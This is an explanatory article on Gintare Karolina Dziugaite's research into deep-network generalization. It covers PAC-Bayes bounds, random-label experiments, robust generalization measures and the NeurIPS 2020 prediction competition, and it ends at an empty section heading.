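# Gintare Karolina Dziugaite on generalization theory and mechanistic unlearning

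## Who is Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, and which problems does she study?

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind in Toronto. She studies why neural networks perform well on data outside their training set, and how to remove knowledge from a network after training. In 2017, she and Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, computed error guarantees for deep networks that were tight enough to be informative. She and other co-authors have run experiments on pruning (removing weights from a network) and on linear mode connectivity (whether error stays low along the straight line between two trained networks' weights). Her more recent work is on unlearning, including the 2024 paper *Mechanistic Unlearning*, about removing knowledge from language models.

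Dziugaite studied mathematics at the University of Warwick and then took Part III, the master's course in mathematics at Cambridge. She first did research during a summer internship in computational neuroscience. She moved to machine learning for her doctorate at Cambridge, which Zoubin Ghahramani supervised. She did or began much of her doctoral research as a visiting student at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, and finished her thesis, *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning*, in December 2018. Before joining Google, she led the Trustworthy AI program at Element AI, a Montreal company that the software firm ServiceNow later bought.

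In November 2026, the Quebec AI institute Mila's profile of Dziugaite still listed her as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, an adjunct professor at McGill University's School of Computer Science, and an associate industry member of Mila. A May 2026 paper gives only Mila as her affiliation, but that alone is weak evidence that she has moved.

Almost all of this work is joint. In her thesis, Dziugaite shares credit for the core ideas with Roy and Ghahramani, and states that she did all the theoretical and empirical work herself, except for one set of results she derived with Roy. Her talks cover the same technical topics. *PAC-Bayesian approaches to understanding generalization in deep learning* (2019) was a half-hour workshop talk on error guarantees at the Institute for Advanced Study, and RBC Borealis, a bank's AI research group, has a summary of another talk on the same subject.

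### Training error, test error and bounds

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixels and returns a label. The usual way to set the weights is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD starts from random weights, picks a small random batch of labelled examples, computes which way to move each weight to reduce the error on that batch, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this with new batches for many thousands of steps.

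For a classifier $h$ and a training set $S$ of $m$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the training error is the share of those examples that $h$ gets wrong:

$$\hat R_S(h) = \frac{\#\{i : h(x_i) \neq y_i\}}{m}$$

What a user cares about is the error on new data from the same source, which statisticians call the risk:

$$R_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

Here $D$ is the unknown distribution that produced the examples. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, so practitioners estimate it by measuring the test error on examples they set aside. Generalization is how well the trained model does on such new data, and the gap $R_D(h) - \hat R_S(h)$ is its generalization error. If someone fixed $h$ before looking at the training set, the training error would be an unbiased estimate of the risk. But SGD selects $h$ to fit the training examples, so the training error can be far below the risk, which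 is called overfitting.

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on a model's error on new data. It holds with a stated probability (say 95%) over the random draw of the training set. A bound below 100% is called nonvacuous. A bound of 100% or more is vacuous because no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time, so the bound is true but rules nothing out.

The classical bounds are vacuous by a wide margin for large networks. Many of them rest on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Dziugaite calculated a standard limit on the VC dimension for networks of practical size and got more than ten million, while her training sets held only tens of thousands of examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, such bounds limit the gap to roughly $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $m$ is the number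 of training examples. With $d$ at ten million and $m$ at 60,000, that comes to about 13, or 1,300%.

A held-out test set gives a good estimate of a network's error with little effort, but it shows only that one network works. In her thesis, Dziugaite studies error bounds with two larger aims, to explain when a learning algorithm can be expected to work and to design algorithms with provable guarantees. Other researchers had often defended their bounds with plots showing that they rose and fell with measured error. She set a harder standard, that a bound's value should be close to the error on held-out data, and wrote that "in order to explain generalization, we need nonvacuous bounds".

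### Networks that can memorize anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the problem hard to ignore with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, first with the real labels and then with every training label replaced by a random one. In the second run, a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck", so a network could learn the labels only by memorizing them. They kept the architecture, the optimizer and its settings the same in both runs.

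The networks fitted it anyway. The results below are for training without data augmentation and weight decay, which are usually used to reduce overfitting. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
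| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of noise. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without being retuned for the task. The networks can do this because they are so large. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels to $n$ inputs of dimension $d$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

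The same network, trained the same way, therefore has a gap of about 14 points with real labels and 90 with random ones. An explanation based only on the architecture, the number of weights or the training procedure would predict the same gap for both, so it cannot be right. Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels, is close to its maximum here and gives only a trivial bound. Uniform stability, which measures how much the output of training can change when one example is swapped, does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for both runs. Standard techniques against overfitting do not explain the generalization either. They raised the Inception network's test accuracy on real labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, but most of the generalization was there without them.

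The experiment rules out explanations that ignore the labels and the particular weights that training found, but it does not rule out bounds that use them. Dziugaite pursued these bounds in the thesis.

The puzzle is still open ten years later, and Attri and Guth (2026) call it central to the field in *Memorization in image classification*. They trained 20 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random starting weights and compared their predictions on test images. The networks largely agreed when trained with real labels, but when trained with random labels they agreed only on the training images, which they had all memorized, and disagreed more and more on everything else while each became more confident. So networks that generalize learn roughly the same function, while networks that memorize learn different ones.

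The network also needed to see each image fewer times to fit its random label as the training set grew, so memorization was less like filling in a lookup table than one might expect. The curve that Attri and Guth fitted implies that reaching 95% training accuracy takes roughly 59 passes through the data with 3,125 images and 36 with all 50,000. The effect persisted with random pixels under fixed training settings, so it cannot come from structure that natural images share. Attri and Guth have not identified a mechanism, and they tested only small convolutional networks.

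### Work outside the main lines

Some of her earliest papers were about other problems, although several of them also involve the gap between training data and new data. In *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization*, Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015) trained networks to produce new images. Adversarial training, which was then new, trains the generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real data. They replaced the second network with a fixed formula, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity between generated and real samples with the similarity within each group. They also proved a bound on the error from estimating it on finite data. On handwritten digits, their generator scored 315 on a standard likelihood measure, against a reported 225 for adversarial networks. But the digits had visible flaws, and they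 pointed out that their training objective was closely related to the measure.

In the same year, Dziugaite and Roy studied recommender systems in *Neural Network Matrix Factorization* (2015). These systems commonly predict a viewer's rating of a film by multiplying two lists of learned features and adding up the products. Dziugaite and Roy instead used a small neural network to learn how to combine the features. On a million film ratings, this cut the typical error from 0.883 for plain factorization to 0.843, though two other methods did better, at 0.833 and 0.831. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) describes NeuMF, a later neural recommender, as very closely related to Dziugaite and Roy's method.

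Adversarial images are pictures altered in a way that people can barely see but that makes a classifier fail. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested whether saving such a picture as a JPG file would reverse the effect. Compression mostly reversed the effect of the smallest perturbation, which had lowered the average probability on the network's original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15. After compression, that probability rose to just over 0.4. Compression barely reduced the effect of perturbations five and ten times as large, and they judged it "far from a solution".

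In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) examined the common claim that a model people can understand must be less accurate. Because interpretability has no agreed definition, they modelled the demand for it as a rule that the learner may choose only from some subset of the available classifiers. This rule can lower accuracy, because the subset may exclude the best classifier, or raise it, because a smaller set can leave less room for overfitting. This explains why some studies had found a trade-off and others had found that interpretable models did better. The definition is general, but it assumes that interpretability is a yes-or-no property on which everyone agrees. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) borrowed it to avoid disputes over what interpretability means.

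She has also worked on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. One paper listed by Mila proposes choosing a small subset of the weights before training, so the devices exchange only those weights.

### A position on AI agents

In May 2026 Dziugaite was one of thirty co-authors on a position paper about AI agents, systems that call on language models and other tools to carry out a task. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) argues that the layer that decides which tool to call and when to stop should follow Bayesian decision theory, but that the language models underneath need not. Under this theory, an agent assigns explicit probabilities to what it does not know, updates them as evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the highest expected value.

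They separate the two layers because a language model's probabilities are about the next piece of text. A model can assign a probability near 1 to its next word even when it is quite unclear whether the program it is writing will work. Making the model itself Bayesian would mean averaging over a probability distribution on all its weights, which takes too much computation to be practical.

Their first example is a system that writes code. The controller keeps a probability $p$ that the code will pass its tests. After each message from a tool or model it updates the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$:

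$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{\Pr(\text{message} \mid \text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{message} \mid \text{fail})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fraction compares how likely that message would be for code that passes and for code that fails, estimated from past tasks, and the exponent $\alpha$ gives less weight to unreliable sources. Suppose the controller starts at 50% and a safety checker sends a message three times as likely for code that passes as for code that fails. The probability of success rises to 75% if $\alpha = 1$, but only to about 63% if $\alpha = 0.5$. The controller runs another check only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the resources the check uses.

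The most practical objection is that nobody needs this, because developers already direct agents with prompts and hand-written workflows. These often work well, and there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities holds them back. Papamarkou and colleagues agree for short or low-stakes tasks. But they argue that fixed workflows are hard to design for longer tasks, where uncertainty accumulates, and when agents have more tools, which bring more correlated evidence and harder trade-offs on cost.

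The reply is plausible, but the worked examples are design sketches and do not test a Bayesian controller against a well-prompted one. Correlated evidence is also a problem for the paper's own proposal. Three calls to the same language model may repeat one mistake, and a controller that counts them as independent will become overconfident. The paper acknowledges this and recommends weaker updates, or handing the decision to a person when the controller's confidence is fragile.

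## Can theory guarantee that a deep network will work on new data?

Theory can guarantee this for some networks, but the guarantees are usually much looser than estimates from held-out data, and most apply to an altered version of the trained network. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed what they believed were the first informative guarantees for networks with many more weights than training examples. Their bounds depend on the labels and the trained weights, unlike the explanations that the random-label experiment ruled out.

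### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomized network, whose weights are drawn afresh from a probability distribution for each prediction. The theorem involves two distributions over weights, a prior $P$ that the analyst chooses without using the training data and a posterior $Q$ that can depend on the data in any way. Despite the names, neither has to come from Bayes' rule. The training error $\hat R_S(Q)$ and the risk $R_D(Q)$ are averages over weights drawn from $Q$.

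The bound charges for the distance between the two distributions, which it measures by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $q$ and $p$ are their densities, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \int q(w)\,\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw$$

The divergence is zero when $Q$ equals $P$, and it grows as $Q$ moves onto weights that are unlikely under $P$. For example, if $Q$ is $P$ restricted to a region that has a probability of one in a thousand under $P$, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9.

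David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes theorem in 1999. Dziugaite and Roy used a later version by John Langford and Matthias Seeger. For any prior $P$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training examples, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(Q)\,\|\,R_D(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{m-1}$$

The small kl on the left is the same divergence for two biased coins, one that lands on "wrong" with probability $a$ and one that does so with probability $b$:

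$$\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

To bound the risk, one computes the training error and the right-hand side of the inequality, then finds the largest risk that satisfies it.

The number of weights does not appear in the theorem, so a network with millions of weights can have a small bound if its posterior stays close to the prior. The theorem also holds for every $Q$ at once, so the analyst can search for the $Q$ with the lowest bound after seeing the data. The prior cannot be chosen using the data in this way, and much of Dziugaite's later work is about partly relaxing that restriction.

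### The 2017 bound

Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into a two-class problem of telling digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They used SGD to train six fully connected networks, each with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, for 20 passes through 55,000 training images. All six ended with almost no training error.

For the prior, they used a Gaussian distribution centered on the random weights from which SGD started. This is valid because the starting weights do not depend on the data. It also works much better than centering the prior at zero. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change a network's function, so every function corresponds to an enormous number of weight settings. The random start makes training more likely to reach some of these settings than others, and if training does not undo that bias, the final weights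 will be closer to the start than to zero.

The posterior was also Gaussian, with its own mean $w_i$ and variance $s_i$ for each weight. If the prior has mean $w_{0,i}$ and a shared variance $\lambda$, the divergence is a sum over the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{(w_i-w_{0,i})^2}{\lambda} + \frac{s_i}{\lambda} - 1 - \ln\frac{s_i}{\lambda}\right]$$

A weight adds to this sum if it moves from its starting value or if its variance differs from the prior's. A weight that the network hardly needs can keep the prior's mean and variance and so add nothing.

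Next they searched for a good posterior by starting from the SGD weights and running 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the means, the variances and $\lambda$. This minimized the training loss of the randomized network plus a penalty based on the divergence. Each step used a new random perturbation of the weights. Tuning $\lambda$ lets the data influence the prior, so they restricted its final value to a list fixed in advance and loosened the bound slightly to account for the choice. Finally, they drew 150,000 networks from the posterior to estimate its training error, added a margin for sampling error, and solved the inequality for the risk. The resulting bounds hold with probability 96.5%.

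A network with one hidden layer of 600 units had the smallest bound. Its randomized version had a training error of 0.028 and a divergence of 5,144. Adding the small logarithmic terms and dividing by 54,999 gives a right-hand side of about 0.094. The largest risk $b$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\|b)$ is at most 0.094 is 0.161, so the randomized network's error on new data is at most 16.1%.

A simpler route uses the inequality $2(a-b)^2 \le \mathrm{kl}(a\|b)$, which gives

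$$R_D(Q) \le 0.028 + \sqrt{0.094/2} \approx 0.245$$

The square-root form is also valid, but much looser when the training error is close to zero. Dziugaite and Roy used it during the search because it still has a useful gradient when the exact bound has reached 100%, and then reported the tighter value.

| Hidden layers × units | Weights | KL divergence | Bound on error | Error on held-out data |
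|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 18.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% |

The error rates in the table are for the randomized networks. The bounds grow slowly with network size. The largest network has about seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only about five percentage points higher. With random labels, the same 600-unit architecture has a divergence about 39 times as large as with the true labels. The square-root term alone is then 135%, so the bound doesn't exclude any error rate. This is the right result because that network does no better than guessing on new images.

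Dziugaite and Roy also tried a well-known alternative bound based on the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along paths through the network. Many theorists thought such norm-based bounds explained generalization at least qualitatively. On a 600-unit network, the bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. Penalizing large path norms helped only when the penalty was so strong that training error stayed at roughly 20% to 30%.

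The main limit of the 2017 result is that the guarantee covers randomly perturbed versions of the network, not the single network that SGD produced. The perturbed versions have a higher error (3.4% against 1.8% for the 600-unit network), and a bound on their average error does not rule out a high error for a particular setting of the weights. The task was also very easy, and all the networks were fully connected. The bounds were about five to seven times the held-out error, so they prove that the networks generalize to some extent but do not explain why they do so well.

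### Flat minima and the prior

Dziugaite and Roy based the method on the hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only when they are surrounded by a large volume of solutions that are nearly as good, a region called a flat minimum. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalize well because they take less information to describe. The weights in a flat minimum can be written with only a few digits, whereas those in a sharp minimum need many because a small rounding error ruins the network's performance.

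The KL divergence reflects the same idea. It stays small in a flat region because the posterior can spread out to nearly the prior's width without raising the training error. In a sharp region, the posterior must be narrow, so the term $-\ln(s_i/\lambda)$ becomes large for many weights.

The experiments fit the hypothesis. With real labels, the SGD solution was closer to the posterior's center than any of 10,000 random draws, in units that account for the posterior's spread. So the wide region that the search found contained the original solution. With random labels, the search moved far from the SGD solution. But these results do not establish that SGD finds flat regions in general, or that their flatness causes good generalization.

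Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues had proposed an algorithm, Entropy-SGD, that looks for flat regions directly. Instead of the training error at $w$, it uses an average over the surrounding weights, called the local entropy:

$$F(w) = \ln\int \exp\!\Big(-\tau \hat R_S(w') - \frac{\tau\gamma}{2}\|w'-w\|^2\Big)\,dw'$$

This quantity is large when many weight settings $w'$ near $w$ have low training error. The constant $\tau$ controls how much low error counts, and $\gamma$ controls how near $w'$ must be to $w$.

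Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, proved that the weights $w$ that maximize local entropy are exactly those that minimize a PAC-Bayes bound whose *prior* is centered at $w$. The posterior in that bound is the prior reweighted toward low training error. Because Entropy-SGD learns $w$ from the training data, the prior depends on the data, so the theorem no longer applies and the bound does not certify the result. The failure also shows up in practice, where Entropy-SGD with its published noise settings quickly reached zero training error on random labels, just as SGD does.

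The repair uses the fact that a prior can depend on the data's distribution, just not on the particular sample. If changing any one training example barely affects the choice of prior, the prior mostly reflects the distribution. Differential privacy makes this exact. A randomized procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, proved that a prior chosen this way still gives a valid bound, with $\ln(4\sqrt m/\delta)$ as its logarithmic term and an extra cost of

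$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A small $\varepsilon$ makes this penalty negligible, but the prior then barely depends on the data, so the divergence stays large. The best $\varepsilon$ is often far below 1.

Exact private sampling is usually intractable for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy showed that the prior's center only needs to be close, in a suitable sense, to a private one. This made it possible to use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with random noise added at each step. Under certain conditions, the distribution of SGLD's weights approaches a private one over a long run.

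With this change, Entropy-SGD no longer overfitted random labels. On two-class MNIST, a convolutional network had about 2% test error, and Dziugaite and Roy computed a bound of about 3%. This bound is much tighter than the earlier 16%, but it is not a proven guarantee, because it assumes that SGLD had converged, which nobody knows how to check. They therefore called the bounds "optimistic". The error was also 5 to 10 times that of ordinary SGD. They suggested there may be a basic trade-off between learning quickly, reaching low error and being able to certify the result.

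### Learning the prior from part of the data

A more direct way to get an informed prior is to split the data. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, studied bounds in which $m$ of the $n$ training examples help to choose the prior and only the other $n-m$ enter the bound. The learning algorithm still trains on all $n$. The divergence is divided by $n-m$ instead of $n$, which loosens the bound, but the divergence itself shrinks because the prior can already reflect much of what the algorithm will learn.

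Other researchers had used this trick, but Dziugaite and colleagues were the first to prove that it can be necessary. An analyst who knew the true data distribution could choose the best possible prior that ignores the sample. For the bounds they studied, this "oracle" prior is the average of the posteriors over all possible training sets. They found that a prior based on part of the sample sometimes gives a tighter bound than even the oracle prior.

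Their example is a linear classifier that learns from 100 examples, taking smaller and smaller steps. Most input dimensions are pure noise, and the early examples leave the most noise in the weights because their steps are largest. No fixed prior can predict this noise, and even the oracle prior gives a bound above 100%. A prior that uses the first 24 examples predicts most of it, which lowers the bound to about 15%.

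On MNIST, the approach gave a bound of 11%, against 46% for the best published bound used for comparison. The posterior was centered exactly on the weights that SGD had learned, whereas in 2017 the search could move the center to improve the bound. The certified network was therefore closer to the one SGD had trained, though it was still randomized.

A prior learned from half the data already contains much of what makes the network good, and the bound does not explain why that first half of training worked. It mainly certifies that the rest of training did not overfit. This is useful for a guarantee, but it explains less about why deep networks work on new data.

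### Two challenges to whole families of bounds

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that most attempts to explain generalization might be unable to succeed. These attempts relied on uniform convergence: they placed the trained network in some class of networks and bounded the worst gap between training error and risk across the class. Nagarajan and Kolter built a simple problem in which an SGD-like algorithm reaches zero training error and low risk, but every class likely to contain its output also contains classifiers with a large gap. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted the example but replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a different predictor $Q$ that stays close to the learned one, $h$. The expected gap for $h$ then splits into three parts:

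$$\mathbb{E}[R_D(h)-\hat R_S(h)] = \mathbb{E}[R_D(h)-R_D(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[R_D(Q)-\hat R_S(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat R_S(Q)-\hat R_S(h)]$$

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence. In one example, linear regression with more features than observations, the surrogate comes from applying the same fitting method to noiseless labels. Negrea and colleagues first claimed a new risk bound under weaker conditions than earlier work, but Alexander Tsigler found a missing assumption, and the corrected bound essentially matches the earlier one. The defense therefore shows that uniform convergence can supply part of the argument for generalization, but it does not give a way to compute a guarantee for a real network, since nobody has the noiseless labels.

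With Mahdi Haghifam, Jeffrey Negrea and others, Dziugaite has also studied bounds based on how much the learned weights reveal about the training set. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the weights $W$ have mutual information $I(W;S)$ with a sample $S$ of $m$ examples, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most $\sqrt{I(W;S)/(2m)}$. This is closely related to PAC-Bayes, because the mutual information equals the expected KL divergence under the oracle prior. Dziugaite and colleagues noted that when the prior uses part of the data, this becomes a conditional mutual information. In 2019, Negrea, Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues used this to tighten bounds for SGLD. Their prior predicts each step from a subset of the examples, so the bound depends only on the error of those predictions.

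Dziugaite later helped prove that such bounds have limits even in stochastic convex optimization, a much simpler setting where the loss surface has no bad local minima and gradient descent provably works well. In 2023, she, Haghifam and colleagues proved that several standard information-theoretic and PAC-Bayes bounds cannot recover the best known error rates for gradient descent in this setting, even if Gaussian noise is added to the final weights. In 2024, she, Idan Attias and colleagues proved that on some of these problems, any algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss must reveal on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits about its training set. About $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to learn the task, so a learner that uses only about that many has to memorize a constant fraction of them. A bound that grows with the amount of memorized information then stays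 large however much data there is, even though the learner generalizes.

### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

Bounds now exist for much larger models, but many still apply to a different network from the one that was trained. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained nonvacuous bounds for language models as large as LLaMA 2. Than and Phan pointed out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that these bounds cover versions of the models compressed to as little as 2 bits per weight and may not hold for the originals. Than and Phan instead sought bounds that need no change to the trained network. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses certifiable surrogates that stand in for the trained model to derive its bounds.

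The bounds for language models are also weak. Loss is usually measured in bits per token (a word or piece of a word), so a natural test of whether a bound is nonvacuous is whether it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the features active inside a model instead of by its weights. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, the measured loss was 7.37 bits and the bound was 14.84, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The model did about as well as guessing among 165 tokens, but the bound guarantees only that it does as well as guessing among about 29,000. The result was better for Gemma-2B, a larger model, with a bound of 13.60 bits compared with 17.97 for guessing. Both results used 200,000 calibration samples. With 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rose to 20.11 bits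 and became vacuous.

Bounds can be more practical when they cover only a small part of the system. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the language model fixed and bounds the error of a prompt chosen to suit a task. A uniform prior, which treats all possible prompts alike, would give a divergence of about 540 for 50-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is far too large for a few hundred examples. More informative priors reduce the divergence, for the same reason as in Dziugaite's work on images. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this research to a newer kind of training, in which software checks a model's answers and rewards correct ones.

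Dziugaite's own recent theory concerns what makes generalization possible in the data itself. In *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, Dziugaite and Roy (2025) built on a result by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues about drawing networks at random until one fits the training data. That network will probably generalize if some small "teacher" network could do the task, because small teachers correspond to a relatively large share of the random draws. Dziugaite and Roy gave a short PAC-Bayes proof and extended the result to tasks that no teacher does perfectly. They defined the complexity $C(\varepsilon)$ of a dataset as the size of the smallest network whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

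This connects to scaling laws, the regular curves along which error falls as training data grows. If $C(\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-p}$, their bound falls like $n^{-1/(p+1)}$ with $n$ examples. With $p=9$, cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten billion times as much data. They also reasoned in reverse that if measured error falls more slowly than this, the data must be more complex than $\varepsilon^{-p}$ growth implies. For real networks this is evidence and not proof, because the theorem covers networks drawn from a particular random distribution, while the measured curves come from ordinary training.

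The method does not yet give strong guarantees either. In slides on the paper, Dziugaite and Roy described a teacher for MNIST with three hidden units and an error of 14.5%. That teacher would give a bound of 37.4% if its weights could be stored in 4 bits each, which they had not tried. They also noted that the bounds are tightest when the trained network is no larger than the teacher, but the networks that made generalization puzzling are far larger than their tasks seem to need.

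## Which explanations of generalization survive experiments?

No single-number explanation of generalization has survived every test, although several work within limits. A bound can be too loose to guarantee anything and still rank networks correctly, which would suggest that it depends on the properties that matter for generalization. Researchers call a number used this way a generalization measure. They compute it from a trained network and its training data, and it should increase with the gap between training and test error. Dziugaite has helped test such measures. She has also studied training more directly, experimentally copying networks partway through training or removing weights or training examples.

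### How averages hide failures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied the training settings, checked whether each measure moved in the same direction as the generalization gap, and averaged the results. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging and argued that a measure should be judged by its worst case. If a measure is right about nine kinds of change but always wrong about a tenth, such as an increase in depth, its average error rate is only 10%, even though the theory behind it is wrong about depth.

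They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using five learning rates, five depths, five widths and four training-set sizes. That gives 1,000 combinations, and they trained each one ten times with different random seeds. Two combinations that differ in one setting form an "environment" with 100 pairs of networks. If one network in a pair has measure $C$ and gap $G$, and the other has $C'$ and $G'$, the sign-error in environment $e$ is

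$$\mathrm{SE}(e,C)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\mathrm{sgn}(G'-G)\,\mathrm{sgn}(C'-C)\big]$$

The sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure and the generalization gap move in opposite directions, so a coin flip scores 0.5. The robust sign-error is the highest value over all environments. To reduce noise, Dziugaite and her coauthors dropped pairs whose test errors were too close to tell apart and gave more weight to larger differences. This left only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width, because width hardly affected the gap.

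Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures got the direction wrong for every random seed in at least one environment.

How often the measures failed depended on what was varied. Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. This was not guaranteed, because the norms inside a bound can grow with more data, and for some shallow, narrow networks they grew fast enough to raise the whole measure. When the learning rate changed, norm-based measures did better than the others. No measure was reliable when width changed. Changes in depth were also difficult, but a few flatness-based PAC-Bayes measures worked in part of the range. One of them, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, did well when networks went from three blocks of layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks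 overfitted badly.

Dziugaite and colleagues did not require a measure to hold up under every conceivable change, and they used a linear classifier to explain why. A bound on the classifier's error can be proportional to the norm of its weight vector and may match the real error well. But doubling every weight doubles the bound without changing any prediction. The norm results from the data and the training method, so it can track error under ordinary training without causing it.

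The results also depend on the networks used. In the 2019 study, some measures predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, but in the 2020 study none did much better than chance, even on average. Most networks in the 2019 study used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but none in the 2020 study did.

### The 2020 competition

Dziugaite, then at Element AI, was also one of ten organizers of a competition on this problem at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2020. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. The organizers ran the code on networks the entrants could not see. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but two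 with the same architecture and regularization could differ by as much as 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

The scoring was closer to a worst-case test than to an average. For each pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which one the measure ranks higher and $V_g$ which one has the larger gap. The score is the share of the uncertainty about $V_g$ that knowing $V_\mu$ removes, among networks that share some settings $O$:

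$$\hat I(V_g,V_\mu\mid O)=\frac{I(V_g;V_\mu\mid O)}{H(V_g\mid O)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. The organizers took the lowest value over different choices of $O$, so a measure that only detects depth scores zero, because it adds no information once the depth is known. They then averaged over the collections of networks, so a measure could win despite failing on one dataset.

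The winning entry, *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020), multiplied two quantities. The first compares how scattered a network's internal representations are within each class with how far apart the classes are. The second is the network's error rate on blends of two training images from the same class. The product averaged about 23 out of 100 on the four final collections of networks. It scored highest (43.99) on networks trained on photographs of flowers and lowest (9.24) on networks trained on pictures of clothing, with 12.59 and 25.86 on the other two collections. On the practice collection of CIFAR-10 networks, it scored 0.00.

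Dziugaite also co-authored the competition's results paper, *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (Jiang, Natekar and colleagues, 2021), which describes the top three entries and their common failures. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization* (2021) took the competition as a sign that the field needed more robust and efficient measures.

### Measures since the competition

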